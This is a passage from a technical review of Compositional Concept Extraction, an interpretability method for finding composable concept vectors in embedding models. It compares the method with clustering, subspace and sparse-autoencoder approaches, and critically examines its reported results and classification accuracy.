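| Compositionality score (lower is better) | CLEVR | 3.163 | 3.367 (dictionary learning) | 3.162 |
| | Birds | 0.459 | 0.472 (PCA) | 0.462 |
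| | Statements | 3.689 | 3.708 (dictionary learning) | 3.743 |
| Precision on composites | CLEVR | 1.000 | 0.981 (PCA) | 1.000 |
| | Birds | 0.648 | 0.663 (PCA) | 0.808 |
| | Statements | 0.545 | 0.551 (k-means) | 0.625 |

On CLEVR, CCE recovers the basic concepts almost perfectly. A cosine of 0.992 is an angle of about 7 degrees, and all six basic concepts have a ROC-AUC of 1.000. Its lower scores on the nine combinations are a good sign, because they show that CCE found the parts. Its best ROC-AUC for a combination averages 0.915, below the 0.98 of k-means, which had found conjunction vectors. A perfect "sphere" vector used to detect red spheres would be expected to reach 0.875, because it can't tell them from green and blue ones.

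On the other two datasets, CCE scores highest on the first two measures but not on precision. PCA, k-means and dictionary learning have higher precision on the birds, and k-means has higher precision on the statements. Apart from PCA's lead of 0.015 on the birds, these differences are smaller than the variation between runs, so it is fairer to call CCE about equal to the others. CCE closes 56% of the gap between random vectors and labelled means on the birds and 51% on the statements, about the same as k-means.

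Stein and colleagues write that CCE has the best score in all cases. This is true of the compositionality score, but they don't comment on CCE's precision on the birds or the statements. In their undated draft, they reported that CCE had the highest precision on all three datasets, with 0.679 on the birds and 0.615 on the statements. CCE lost that lead in the revised experiments.

The cosines also allow for large errors. A cosine of 0.770 is an angle of about 40 degrees, barely better than dictionary learning's 42 degrees on CLEVR, where its vectors failed. On the birds, going by appendix values that appear to be cosines, CCE is ahead of k-means on four of the six labels (white, black, small and medium), level on "brown", and slightly behind on "large".

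The draft has two contradictory tables of cosines for the statements. In one, CCE finds all three topics almost exactly (0.995 or higher) but not truth (0.51). In the other, which also appears in the published paper, the cosine is 0.90 for truth and only 0.64 for "invention". The published variation between runs is tiny, so a change of settings seems more likely than chance to explain the difference.

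### Taking the method apart

Stein and colleagues tested CCE on CLEVR without the regulariser. They also tried replacing the silhouette with a cross-entropy loss, adapted from earlier work that treats the current clusters as labels and trains a network to predict them.

| CLEVR | Precision | Compositionality score | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full CCE | 1.00 | 3.41 | 0.99 |
| Without the regulariser | 0.97 | 3.81 | 0.78 |
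| Cross-entropy for silhouette | 0.94 | 3.44 | 0.89 |

Removing the regulariser lowers the cosine most. This fits the example above, in which the silhouette couldn't distinguish a correct subspace from a tilted one. A space with hundreds of dimensions has many directions in which the images barely differ, and tilting P towards them hardly affects the clusters. Precision falls much less, presumably because the linear model behind it can work with tilted vectors.

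The silhouette matters less. Replacing it with cross-entropy lowers the cosine from 0.81 to 0.75 on the statements and from 0.77 to 0.76 on the birds. On CLEVR, the results with cross-entropy vary so much between runs (by 0.10 for the cosine) that it may work perfectly in some and badly in others.

The full method's compositionality score is 3.41 in this table but 3.163 in the main results. The variation between runs also differs, at 0.18 here and 0.000 there. With 3.41, CCE would come second on CLEVR to dictionary learning, which scores 3.367. CCE's score on the birds also differs, at 0.48 in the ablation, which is worse than PCA's 0.472, and 0.459 in the main table.

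The lower figure for CLEVR is more plausible. A cosine of 0.99 implies that every vector is within about 8 degrees of its labelled mean, so the score should be roughly 3.2. A score of 3.41 is hard to reconcile with the cosine in the same row, unless the calculation sometimes matched a label to the wrong vector.

Something similar seems to have happened when Stein and colleagues repeated the CLEVR experiment with other image models:

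| Model | Measure | CCE | Best other method | Labelled means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | Precision | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| | Compositionality score | 3.87 | 3.98 | 3.69 |
| | Cosine | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| ResNet-50 | Precision | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| | Compositionality score | 1.78 | 1.92 | 1.77 |
| | Cosine | 0.96 | 0.69 | 1.00 |

For the vision transformer, CCE's vectors match the labelled means almost perfectly, yet their compositionality score is clearly worse than that of the means and varies by 0.25 between runs. This is inconsistent, because vectors with the same directions must get the same score. The draft gives a score of 3.688, which is what the cosine predicts. Even so, the cosines are good evidence that CCE's success on CLEVR doesn't depend on CLIP. The researchers didn't repeat the bird experiment with other models.

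### Rare and correlated concepts

CLEVR is also unusually well balanced. Stein and colleagues removed between 10% and 90% of the red images, and CCE's vectors moved further from the labelled means as they removed more. The average cosine similarities they plot lie between 0.65 and 1.

One possible explanation is that the silhouette is an average over images. Removing 90% of the red images leaves red at only about 5% of the dataset, so splitting the green images in two could raise the average as much as keeping red separate. Most concepts in natural photographs appear in less than 5% of images.

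Removing red images at random leaves colour and shape independent of each other, so the experiment doesn't test correlated attributes. The four points give an idea of what would happen if the attributes were correlated. Suppose again that red cubes and blue spheres are three times as common as the other two objects. The average red embedding is then (2, 0.5), and the regulariser pulls the first subspace towards it, while the silhouette is still highest along the true colour axis. With the objective as printed and a large number of images, the best compromise is a tilt of about 9 degrees, which is better than PCA's 17 degrees on the same data.

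The usual evaluation, which measures cosine similarity to the labelled mean, would understate this success. CCE's "cube" vector would be 9 degrees from the true direction but would score only 0.59, because the labelled mean is off by 45 degrees. If colour and size are correlated in the bird photographs, errors in the reference vectors could explain part of CCE's shortfall there.

### Settings and running time

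CCE needs more decisions from the user than the methods it competes with. The settings that Stein and colleagues list are:

| Dataset | Concepts per attribute (K) | Attributes (M) | Vectors in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Birds, controlled | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| Birds, full | 20 | 5 | 100 |
| Statements, controlled | 4, 2 and 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Statements, full | 12 | 10 | 120 |
| HAM10000 | 20 | 25 | 500 |
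| 20 Newsgroups | 15 | 30 | 450 |

On CLEVR, K equals the true number of colours and of shapes. On the controlled statements, K changes from round to round, and in one round it is two, the right number for true and false. Stein and colleagues don't explain how they chose these values, and someone without labels wouldn't know them. The ablations don't vary K or M on the controlled datasets, so it's unclear how much a wrong choice would hurt. The bird dataset comes closest to testing this, since K is 5 for attributes with three concepts. CCE does much worse there than on CLEVR, but the photographs are also harder.

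CCE always returns M sets of concepts, even if the data doesn't have M attributes. CLEVR's labels cover two attributes, but CCE runs three rounds, and the third returns three more vectors from the remaining variation.

The paper doesn't give S, the dimension of each subspace. S matters when M is large because each round uses up S dimensions, a limit that sparse autoencoders don't have. Twenty equally distinct concepts need 19 dimensions after centring. If S were 19, the 25 rounds on HAM10000 would use 475 dimensions, nearly all of the 512 in some versions of CLIP.

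CCE is also slow. On HAM10000 it took 7,461 seconds, just over two hours, compared with 3 seconds for k-means, 166 for semi-non-negative factorisation and 368 for dictionary learning. On the newsgroup posts it took 7,947 seconds. The rounds can't run in parallel, because each one needs the embeddings from the previous round. Two hours is acceptable for something a researcher does once per dataset, but scaling could be a bigger obstacle. An exact silhouette compares every pair of inputs, so ten times as many inputs make a hundred times as many pairs.

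### Examples without labels

On the full datasets, Stein and colleagues judged composition by eye, adding pairs of named vectors and looking at the top inputs for each sum. On the bird photographs, "white birds" plus "birds in hands" gave white birds in people's hands, and "orange birds" plus "framed birds" gave orange birds in framed pictures. The dataset has no labels for "in hands" or "framed", so CCE can find unannotated concepts. Among the newsgroup posts, "sports" plus "text ending in '...'" gave sports posts ending in "...".

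The paper shows eight sums for the birds. With five attributes of 20 concepts each, there are 4,000 pairs of vectors from different subspaces, and Stein and colleagues don't report how they chose the eight or how many of the others failed. A sum can also look right because one of its concepts already returns a fitting example on its own. For "asking for suggestions" plus "items for sale", one of the two posts shown is from someone who wants advice on buying an oscilloscope, and the same post is among the top results for "asking for suggestions" alone.

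GPT-4o's names are a useful check because the model wasn't told which vectors went into each sum. The table lists its names next to those of Stein and colleagues, matched by content. It covers all the bird sums they gave GPT-4o and four of the five from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs.

| Sum, as the researchers name it | Sum, as GPT-4o names it |
|---|---|
| Framed hummingbirds | Hummingbirds |
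| Black birds in foliage | Black birds |
| Brown birds eating | Wrens |
| White birds eating | Birds with fish in their beaks |
| Dogs sleeping | Sleeping dogs |
| Pairs of wild animals | Animals in pairs |
| Bridges with green | British heritage and infrastructure |
| Artistic and scientific | Vintage and everyday objects |

GPT-4o gave three of the four bird sums the same name as the first vector alone. The names for the sleeping dogs and the pairs of animals clearly combine both parts, but the last two names have little to do with either. GPT-4o may have overlooked a detail such as a frame, and newer models would probably do better. But a person who already knows that a sum should show "brown birds eating" is likely to see it in the images, so the researchers' own names are weak evidence that the vectors compose.

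## What other methods search for concept sets with structure?

CCE repeatedly clusters the data and removes the subspace that holds the clusters. This basic loop is older than foundation models. Data-mining researchers studied a very similar problem, called non-redundant clustering, in which the goal is to find several different ways to group the same objects. *Discovering Non-Redundant K-Means Clusterings in Optimal Subspaces* (Mautz, Ye and colleagues, 2018) uses grouping by shape or by colour as its example. More recent methods look for subspaces inside language models, learn concepts from a single image, start from a list of words, or build extra structure into SAEs.

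### Several clusterings of the same data

Cui, Fern and Dy (2007), in *Non-Redundant Multi-View Clustering Via Orthogonalization*, cluster the data first and find the subspace afterwards. They centre the data, run k-means and apply PCA to the k cluster centres, which gives a subspace A with k − 1 dimensions. Then they replace the data X with

(I − A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ)X

and start again. If A's columns have length 1 and are at right angles, this is the same removal step as in CCE. For text, Cui and colleagues also use spherical k-means, as CCE does.

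CCE adjusts the subspace during clustering, so it can in principle find an attribute that accounts for little of the overall variation. Cui and colleagues instead run k-means on nearly the whole space, so each round tends to find the grouping that accounts for the most remaining variation.

One of their tests, which closely resembles the earlier four-point example, has four clusters of 125 points in a plane, with k set to 2. The first round paired the clusters one way, and the second paired them the other way. With photographs of 20 people, a first round with 20 clusters mostly separated the people, and a second with four clusters roughly separated their poses. Web pages from four universities split first by topic and then by university, though only loosely. Of the 226 pages from Cornell, 103 fell in one cluster and 86 in another.

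Orthogonality makes the groupings different but not necessarily meaningful. On handwritten digits, neither round produced a grouping that matches an attribute a person would be likely to name. The main groups were {0, 4, 6}, {1, 7, 8} and {2, 3, 5, 9} in the first round, and {0, 3, 5, 7, 9}, {1, 2, 6, 8} and {4} in the second.

Mautz and colleagues' algorithm finds all the subspaces simultaneously. It rotates the space, divides it into orthogonal subspaces and runs k-means in each. It can also add a subspace for variation that has no clusters. Niu, Dy and Jordan (2010), in *Multiple Non-Redundant Spectral Clustering Views*, also learn the subspaces simultaneously, and penalize redundancy between the groupings.

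These methods, like CCE, need the user to say how many subspaces and clusters to look for. *Automatic Parameter Selection for Non-Redundant Clustering* (Leiber, Mautz and colleagues, 2023) presents AutoNR, which chooses both numbers automatically. It splits and merges subspaces whenever this reduces the number of bits needed to describe the clusters and the data. On 10,000 small images, each showing one of six letters in one of three colours with one of four corners marked, AutoNR perfectly recovered the groupings by letter, colour and marked corner. Each of the four competing methods did worse on at least two of these groupings.

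AutoNR failed to separate colour from shape on 288 images of red and green boxes and balls. It returned one subspace whose clusters were the conjunctions "red box", "green box", "red ball" and "green ball". Its normalised mutual information with the labels (1 is a perfect match) was 0.62 to 0.64 for both colour and shape. Four perfect conjunction clusters would score about 0.67 on each with the usual normalisation.

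Leiber and colleagues explain that splitting this subspace in two would have made the description longer, which suggests that colour and shape aren't additive in these features. If they were, splitting should have shortened the description, because two pairs of centres on separate lines take fewer numbers to describe than four centres in a plane, and recording an object's cluster takes two bits either way.

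### Neighbor distance minimization

*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) comes closest to CCE's aim. Its method, neighbor distance minimization (NDM), divides a language model's internal states into orthogonal subspaces without labels. NDM looks for groups of mutually exclusive features, which are much the same as attributes. For example, if the subject of a sentence is Alice, it can't be Bob.

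Huang and Hahn argue that keeping such groups orthogonal helps a model because features that occur together interfere with each other unless their directions are orthogonal. Features that never occur together can share directions with little interference. To test this, they trained a small network to compress 40 features, in two exclusive groups of 20, into 12 numbers. Features from different groups ended up orthogonal, and each group took up five dimensions. The orthogonality was weaker when each group was inactive 75% of the time, so that the two groups were rarely active together.

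To find the subspaces, NDM learns a rotation R (which may include a reflection) and cuts the rotated coordinates into blocks, one per subspace. Within each block s, it finds the nearest neighbour n* of every internal state n. It then adjusts R to

minimise (1/N) Σₛ Σₙ ‖ĥₙ⁽ˢ⁾ − ĥₙ*⁽ˢ⁾‖, where ĥₙ = Rhₙ

In the four-point example, the correct axes reduce this to zero, because the red cube and the red sphere coincide on the colour axis, and the red cube and the blue cube coincide on the shape axis. If the axes instead run along (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8), the average distance to the nearest neighbour is 1.2 on each, for a total of 2.4.

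When there are many slightly different images of each object, every image has a close neighbour for any choice of axes. The correct axes still do better because they put twice as many images in each cluster, which roughly halves the distance between neighbours.

Huang and Hahn also give an argument that doesn't depend on exclusive groups. Small distances between neighbours indicate low entropy, which means the states are concentrated in few places. The total correlation between subspaces is

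C = Σₛ H(Xₛ) − H(X₁, …, X_S)

where H is entropy. A rotation can't change the last term, so lowering the entropy within each subspace makes the subspaces less dependent on one another.

NDM determines the number and size of the subspaces in a separate step. It starts with many small subspaces of equal size and regularly estimates the mutual information between each pair, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It then divides this value by the pair's total number of dimensions. If the result exceeds a threshold, NDM merges the two subspaces and continues training.

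Correlated attributes could therefore end up in one subspace. Suppose again that red cubes and blue spheres are three times as common as the other two objects. Colour and shape then share about 0.13 nats of information (a nat is about 1.44 bits), or 0.065 per dimension. The threshold in Huang and Hahn's toy experiments was 0.04, so NDM would merge colour and shape. In their language-model experiments, where subspaces start with 32 dimensions, the same correlation would be far below the threshold.

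Unlike CCE, NDM trains all its subspaces together and can correct one while improving another. Its parametrisation of R also keeps the subspaces exactly orthogonal, which CCE's published pseudo-code doesn't guarantee. But NDM can still get stuck with a subspace that mixes two groups. In the toy experiments, Huang and Hahn addressed this by randomly remixing pairs of bad subspaces, but remixing became less effective with more features and didn't help with language models.

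NDM recovered the correct subspaces in two toy networks with 40 features each. Its results were close but imperfect with 160 features in 32 dimensions and with 400 features in 64 dimensions.

Huang and Hahn chose GPT-2 Small as their real model because earlier research had worked out in detail how it performs certain tasks. One test uses sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should continue with a number above 32. They replaced the contents of one subspace at a time with those from a sentence about 1701 and measured how much less likely a valid answer became. One 64-dimensional subspace lowered the probability by 30 percentage points, and no other lowered it by more than about 5 points. The model therefore seems to store the starting year mostly in one subspace.

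Huang and Hahn ran five such tests and used the Gini coefficient to measure how concentrated the effects were. It is 0 if all subspaces have the same effect and close to 1 if one subspace has all the effect. They also divided the effects by each subspace's dimension and by its variance, because otherwise a very large subspace could hold everything and still score well. The table shows the average of each version of the coefficient over the five tests.

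| Gini coefficient | NDM | Grouped SAE vectors | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw effect | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.35 |
| Effect per dimension | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| Effect per unit of variance | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Average of all three | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.21 |

NDM's lead over grouped SAE vectors comes almost entirely from the two adjusted versions. PCA averaged 0.38 or 0.32, depending on the order of its components. The 0.71 is also the best of 24 combinations of settings, which Huang and Hahn compared on these same tests. This probably overstates NDM's performance a little, but 22 of the 24 beat 0.56. When trained on OpenWebText, which resembles GPT-2's own training data, NDM reached only 0.61 at best.

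Replacing one subspace while keeping the others is a kind of composition test, because it combines the year from one input with the rest of another. But it doesn't test concept vectors, because NDM returns only subspaces. Getting a vector for "red" would still require clustering the states within the colour subspace.

The subspaces are also coarse. In GPT-2, they separated the current word, the previous word, the position in the text and the topic. Huang and Hahn expect variables with few values, such as sentiment, to occupy subspaces much smaller than 32 dimensions, which NDM would miss with these settings.

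Like CCE, NDM assumes that the model's subspaces are orthogonal. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (2023) also represents concepts as subspaces but lets them lie at any angle to each other. The paper tests a variant that rotates each subspace to be orthogonal to those already chosen, and reports evidence that the result is less faithful to the model. But this variant changes subspaces that were found without the constraint, so a method that looks for orthogonal subspaces from the start might do better.

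### Concepts from one image or a list of words

*Intrinsic Concept Extraction Based on Compositional Interpretability* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) criticises CCE for needing many images that contain the same concept. Its method, HyperExpress, works from a single image and uses a diffusion model, which generates pictures from text by gradually removing noise. It learns new "words" for the model that stand for an object and its attributes. For a picture of a golden metal robot, it learns separate words for "robot", "metal" and "gold".

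HyperExpress places the words' vectors in hyperbolic space, a curved space that suits hierarchies because its volume grows quickly with distance from the centre. One part of the training objective separates objects from attributes, and another keeps each attribute within its object's cone. The prompts specify attributes such as colour and material in advance, so HyperExpress learns their values but doesn't discover new attributes.

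Shi and colleagues use Stein and colleagues' definition of composition, with positive weights. They enforce it in a final step that moves the new vectors towards the directions along which ordinary text descriptions vary most, much as PCA would in flat space. To justify this step, they cite Stein and colleagues as having proved that such descriptions compose. But Stein and colleagues' theorems don't prove this, and their experiments with CLIP used image embeddings.

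The results are mixed. The main competitor, ICE, also extracts objects and attributes from one image:

| Measure | HyperExpress | ICE |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity, individual concepts | 0.699 | 0.738 |
| Similarity, combined concepts | 0.786 | 0.822 |
| Accuracy at telling concepts apart, top 1 | 0.504 | 0.325 |
| Accuracy at telling concepts apart, top 3 | 0.736 | 0.518 |

HyperExpress separates concepts much better than ICE, but ICE scores higher on the measure closest to composition, an evaluation of images generated from the extracted concepts. Shi and colleagues respond that ICE's combinations are harder for people to interpret, giving the robot as one example.

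GRACE, which Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026) present in *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*, avoids the problem of naming concepts by starting with a list of words or phrases, typically taken from captions. It compares an image's or video's embedding with the text embedding of each concept and turns the similarities into weights wⱼ that sum to 1. The rebuilt embedding is

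z̃ = Σⱼ wⱼ Qᵀcⱼ

where cⱼ is the text embedding of concept j and Q is a learned rotation that compensates for differences between text and image embeddings. Earlier methods, such as SpLiCE, try to match each original embedding as closely as possible. GRACE instead tries to keep the cosine between every pair of samples the same as before, and to make each rebuilt embedding more similar to its own original than to any other. Additional terms favour using few concepts and giving similar weights to samples from the same labelled category.

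Keeping these relations doesn't make concepts compose. If GRACE preserved every cosine exactly, the rebuilt embeddings would be a rotated copy of the originals scaled to length 1, with the same additive structure as those scaled originals. The weights also depend on each other because they must sum to 1, so the weight for "red" may fall when a scene contains more concepts, even if the object is just as red.

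Peirone and colleagues tested whether GRACE's weights match human judgements of how similar two videos are. The correlation was 0.563, compared with 0.509 for SpLiCE and 0.517 for the original embeddings. GRACE's concepts were also more specific to kinds of video, such as cooking or sports, with a disentanglement score of 53.4 out of 100 compared with SpLiCE's 8.9. Adding the term that uses category labels raised GRACE's score only to 53.9, so the labels don't explain its lead over SpLiCE.

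Even so, some weights reflect associations instead of what an image shows. For photographs of rickshaws, the concept with the highest average weight was "tokyo". Combining "tokyo" with another concept might therefore bring in rickshaws unintentionally.

### Sparse autoencoders with added structure

In research on SAEs, "feature composition" usually refers to a fault in which one vector represents a conjunction such as "red triangle". *Tree SAE* (2026), which builds hierarchy into the dictionary, measures this fault by averaging each vector's highest cosine similarity with any other vector, so lower scores are better.

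Suppose that in the coloured shapes example the colours are equally distinct, as are the shapes, and the two attributes are orthogonal. The six vectors for colours and shapes then score 0, because no two have a positive cosine. The nine conjunction vectors score 0.25, because conjunctions such as "red sphere" and "red cube" overlap. The compositional set therefore scores better. But random vectors in a high-dimensional space also score close to 0, so a low score doesn't show that the vectors represent anything, let alone that they compose.

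Some SAEs reduce the overlap directly. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) trains SAEs on a language model with a penalty on the squared dot products between dictionary vectors. If all vectors have length 1, the dot products between different vectors would add 1.5 to the penalty for the six colour and shape vectors and about 5.6 for the nine conjunctions. The penalty therefore favours the colour and shape vectors, but it is lowest when all vectors are orthogonal, including "red" and "blue", which makes it more like PCA than CCE.

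OrtSAE also penalises overlap between dictionary vectors. *C²R* (2026) argues that OrtSAE's uniform penalty can destroy vectors for rare concepts too early, and proposes a penalty that also depends on how active the vectors are. It reports that combining the two methods improves on OrtSAE alone. Since OrtSAE's penalty targets almost the same quantity as the usual composition measure, a better score on that measure partly results from the training objective. A test with known combinations, like those in CLEVR, would be more convincing.

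*Tree SAE* is one of several attempts to add hierarchy. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) places more specific vectors beneath general ones. It also pushes the encoder's vector for each general feature to be orthogonal to the decoder's vectors for the others. The stated aim is to encourage composition, but the reported benefit is that fewer vectors go unused.

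Matching-pursuit SAEs choose vectors one at a time for each input. The encoder picks the vector that best matches the embedding, subtracts its contribution and repeats this with the remainder. This resembles CCE's removal step, except that CCE removes the same subspace from every embedding. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) uses matching pursuit to capture hierarchies in which general and specific concepts are orthogonal but concepts at the same level can overlap.

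*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tested the method on handwritten digits. The vectors in its dictionary overlapped more overall than those in the dictionaries of four standard SAEs, but the vectors chosen for any one image overlapped little, which is close to the orthogonality pattern that CCE searches for. Measuring overlap across the whole dictionary can therefore mislead, because it would penalise this SAE.

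However, the procedure itself encourages low overlap between the chosen vectors, since subtracting one vector's contribution leaves a remainder orthogonal to it. It doesn't prevent conjunctions. If the dictionary contains "red", "sphere" and "red sphere", the encoder picks "red sphere" first for a red sphere, which leaves no remainder to encode.

Matryoshka SAEs constrain the dictionary instead. During training, the first few vectors have to rebuild every embedding on their own, then a larger group that includes them has to do the same, and so on. Six vectors for three colours and three shapes can rebuild all nine combinations, whereas six conjunction vectors used one at a time would miss three. Later groups still have room for conjunctions. Martin-Linares and Ling cite tests on the language model Gemma-2-2B in a benchmark called SAEBench as evidence that this method reduces conjunctions.

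Martin-Linares and Ling tried to make the general vectors more consistent by repeatedly retraining a Matryoshka SAE. After each round, they kept the encoder directions that contributed most to the model's predictions. After seven rounds, they had a core of 197 directions, and SAEs trained with this core did better on several SAEBench measures. This consistency would help anyone who wants to name concepts once and then combine them, but it doesn't show that the combinations work.

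### Comparisons with CCE

Huang and Hahn, Shi and colleagues, and Peirone and colleagues leave CCE out of their experiments. The table lists what each method needs from the user and which methods its developers compared it with.

| Method | Main inputs from the user | Baselines |
|---|---|---|
| AutoNR | None required | Four other clustering methods |
| NDM | Starting size of subspaces, merging threshold | PCA, random and unrotated axes, grouped SAE vectors |
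| HyperExpress | One image, names of attributes | Break-A-Scene, ConceptExpress, AutoConcept, ICE |
| GRACE | List of concepts, category labels | SpLiCE, EXPLAIN-R |
| Matching-pursuit SAE | Dictionary size, number of active vectors | Four standard SAEs |

Some of these methods would be difficult to compare directly with CCE. HyperExpress works from one image, which leaves CCE nothing to cluster, and GRACE doesn't look for new concepts. NDM and CCE could run on the same embeddings, but someone would have to extract concept vectors from NDM's subspaces before comparing the results.

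The older clustering methods would be the easiest to compare with CCE, but Stein and colleagues' baselines don't include them. Their ablations also don't test Cui and colleagues' method, which runs plain k-means and then removes the subspace. On CLEVR, this simpler method might do nearly as well as CCE. K-means with three clusters would probably find the shapes, which seem to differ more than the colours do, and removing the shape subspace would leave colour as the main labelled difference. On the bird photographs, background and pose account for much of the variation, so CCE's search for a suitable subspace should matter more.

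## Do compositional concepts improve downstream classification?

If concept scores add predictably, classification should be easier with a simple classifier that uses them. Stein and colleagues give this as a reason to want compositional concepts, and they test it on the four full datasets. For each extraction method, they train a linear classifier on the concept scores to predict the class, such as a bird's species or a post's newsgroup, and they vary the number of concepts. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, at the largest number of concepts.

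| Dataset | Concepts | CCE | PCA | K-means | Dictionary learning | SemiNMF | Concept Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 100 | 76.49 | 72.71 | 74.99 | 75.33 | 75.81 | 65.60 |
| Truth | 120 | 87.89 | 87.14 | 87.16 | 87.50 | 87.36 | 84.52 |
| HAM10000 | 500 | 80.05 | 77.42 | 78.67 | 79.65 | 76.30 | 72.71 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 450 | 61.67 | 62.03 | 57.02 | 61.02 | 62.22 | 47.21 |

CCE has the highest accuracy on three datasets, but SemiNMF and PCA both beat it on the newsgroup posts. The paper's abstract nevertheless claims better accuracy on four tasks, and its text says CCE eventually outperforms every unsupervised baseline on all the datasets. DebugML repeats the claim. The text also describes CCE as level with Concept Transformer on HAM10000 at 500 concepts, but CCE leads by more than 7 points in the table.

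CCE's leads over the second-best method are small: 0.68 points on CUB, 0.39 on Truth and 0.40 on HAM10000. On CUB, CCE's accuracy varies by 0.47 points between runs. All six accuracies on Truth are consistent with an average of three runs on a test set of 1,376 statements, a third of the dataset, so CCE's lead there is about five statements. The newsgroup accuracies are consistent with the standard test set of 7,532 posts, on which SemiNMF leads by 41 posts. If the reported variation on these two datasets were in percentage points, it would be far less than one test item, so it is probably a fraction. CCE's ±0.001 on Truth would then mean ±0.1 percentage points.

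CCE does poorly with few concepts. Stein and colleagues acknowledge this but emphasize that its accuracy grows as they add more. A person can read an explanation that uses five concepts but not one that uses 500, so CCE does best when its concepts are least useful as explanations.

### Different vectors, same classifier

A linear classifier chooses its own weights, so it can undo most damage to the concept vectors. Put k concept vectors of length 1 in the columns of a matrix V. The concept scores of an embedding z are then

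s = Vᵀz / ‖z‖

Now mix the vectors by replacing V with VA, where A is any invertible k × k matrix. The new scores are

s′ = DAᵀs

where D is a diagonal matrix that scales the new vectors back to length 1. A classifier with weights w on the old scores gives exactly the same output as one with weights w′ = D⁻¹A⁻¹w on the new scores, because w′ᵀs′ = wᵀs.

For example, suppose "red" and "cube" are unit vectors at right angles, and "sphere" is the opposite of "cube". We can replace the two vectors with "red" plus "cube" and "red" minus "cube", each scaled to unit length, to represent red cubes and red spheres. A classifier that used only the "red" score can add the two new scores instead. The sum is √2 times the old score, so the classifier can make the same predictions. But adding the two new vectors gives the direction of "red" instead of a combination of two concepts, so the new set doesn't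 compose as the old one did.

A linear classifier without regularisation can draw exactly the same boundaries with any two sets of vectors that have the same span (the set of all their weighted sums), even if one set has more vectors. Accuracy therefore mainly measures which information the span keeps.

The vectors can still affect which of the available boundaries training finds. This happens if training penalises large weights or stops early, or if several boundaries fit the data equally well. Even then, some changes to the vectors make no difference. For example, if the vectors are orthonormal and A is a rotation, w′ has the same length as w, so a penalty on squared weights is the same for both sets of vectors.

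The span of the concept vectors may also explain CCE's weakness with few concepts. PCA's k components always span k dimensions, but CCE's vectors from one round all lie in one small subspace, so 20 of them may span far fewer than 20 dimensions. If so, CCE keeps less of the embedding than PCA does with the same number of vectors. This loss would come from grouping concepts into attributes, and it is not evidence about whether the concepts compose.

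### Can concepts beat the raw embeddings?

Stein and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on the raw embeddings. They report that CCE beat this classifier by a large margin on CUB and HAM10000, and suggest that CCE's concepts may be more relevant to the tasks than the embeddings.

The algebra rules out the simplest reading of this. A classifier on concept scores computes

wᵀs + b = (Vw)ᵀz / ‖z‖ + b

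which is also a linear classifier on the embedding scaled to length 1, with weights Vw. Anything the concept classifier can do, a classifier on scaled embeddings can do too. The gain has to come from the scaling, from regularisation or from the way the classifiers were optimised.

Regularisation is a plausible explanation for any gain from concept scores on CUB, whose standard training set has about 30 photographs for each of 200 species. If CLIP's embeddings have 512 entries, as in some versions, a linear classifier trained on them learns about 102,000 weights, while one trained on 100 concept scores learns only 20,000. With fewer weights, the classifier is less able to overfit the training photographs.

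This explanation works less well on HAM10000, because 500 independent vectors would span nearly all of the 512 dimensions in this version of CLIP. PCA is 2.6 points behind CCE, even though PCA's 500 components keep at least as much of the variation as any other 500 vectors. Lost information could hardly account for that gap, so the scale of the scores or the training procedure seems a more likely cause. Always guessing "mole" would be right about 67% of the time, because about that share of the images show ordinary moles.

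Scaling embeddings can help or hurt classification. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) examines a bottleneck model that scores concepts with plain dot products. Images with longer embeddings tended to activate more concepts at full strength (correlation 0.575). Dividing out the lengths made the model's accuracy on species collapse, so the lengths had carried information about the species.

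A fair comparison would scale the embeddings in the same way for both classifiers and tune the regularisation of both on held-out validation data. If CCE still performed better, its subspaces would have discarded mostly noise. This could be useful, but random rotations of the same vectors would discard the same noise.

### Random concepts

The accuracy table has no row for random vectors, although Stein and colleagues include them in their composition tests. Other work on concept bottlenecks suggests that random vectors could achieve high accuracy.

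Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, study bottlenecks with k random concept vectors and embeddings with d entries. They ask how closely a linear classifier on the random scores can imitate any given linear classifier on the embeddings. If the latter has weights w, the expected squared error is at most

λ(1 − k/d)‖w‖² for k < d, and 0 for k ≥ d

where λ is the variance of the embeddings in the direction where they vary most. Random directions capture on average a share k/d of the squared length of w, and only the remainder causes errors. Once there are as many random concepts as dimensions, nothing is lost.

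With 500 concepts and 512 dimensions, the bound is only about 2% of its value with no concepts. Llama-2 13B's embeddings have 5,120 dimensions, so 450 random vectors would capture only about 9% of w on the newsgroup posts. The choice of vectors therefore matters more for the text datasets, where CCE narrowly wins on one and narrowly loses on the other.

Srivastava and colleagues restrict the classifier to an average of five non-zero weights per class to limit how well it can perform with random concepts. The next table gives accuracy in per cent under this restriction. LF-CBM and LaBo take their concepts from lists written by a language model, and VLG-CBM also checks the concepts against the images with an object detector.

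| Image model and dataset | Random | LF-CBM | LaBo | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, CIFAR-10 | 67.6 | 84.1 | 78.7 | 88.6 |
| CLIP, ImageNet | 18.0 | 52.9 | 24.3 | 59.7 |
| CLIP, CUB | 25.4 | 31.4 | 42.0 | 60.4 |
| ResNet-18, CUB | 68.9 | 53.5 | n/a | 75.8 |

With CLIP, limiting the number of concepts separates random concepts from the best ones by a wide margin. With ResNet-18 on the bird dataset, random concepts still reach 68.9% and beat LF-CBM by 15 points. This may be because the network was already trained to recognise these species, so a few arbitrary mixtures of its outputs are enough to tell them apart. The evaluation therefore needs a random baseline as well as a limit on the number of concepts.

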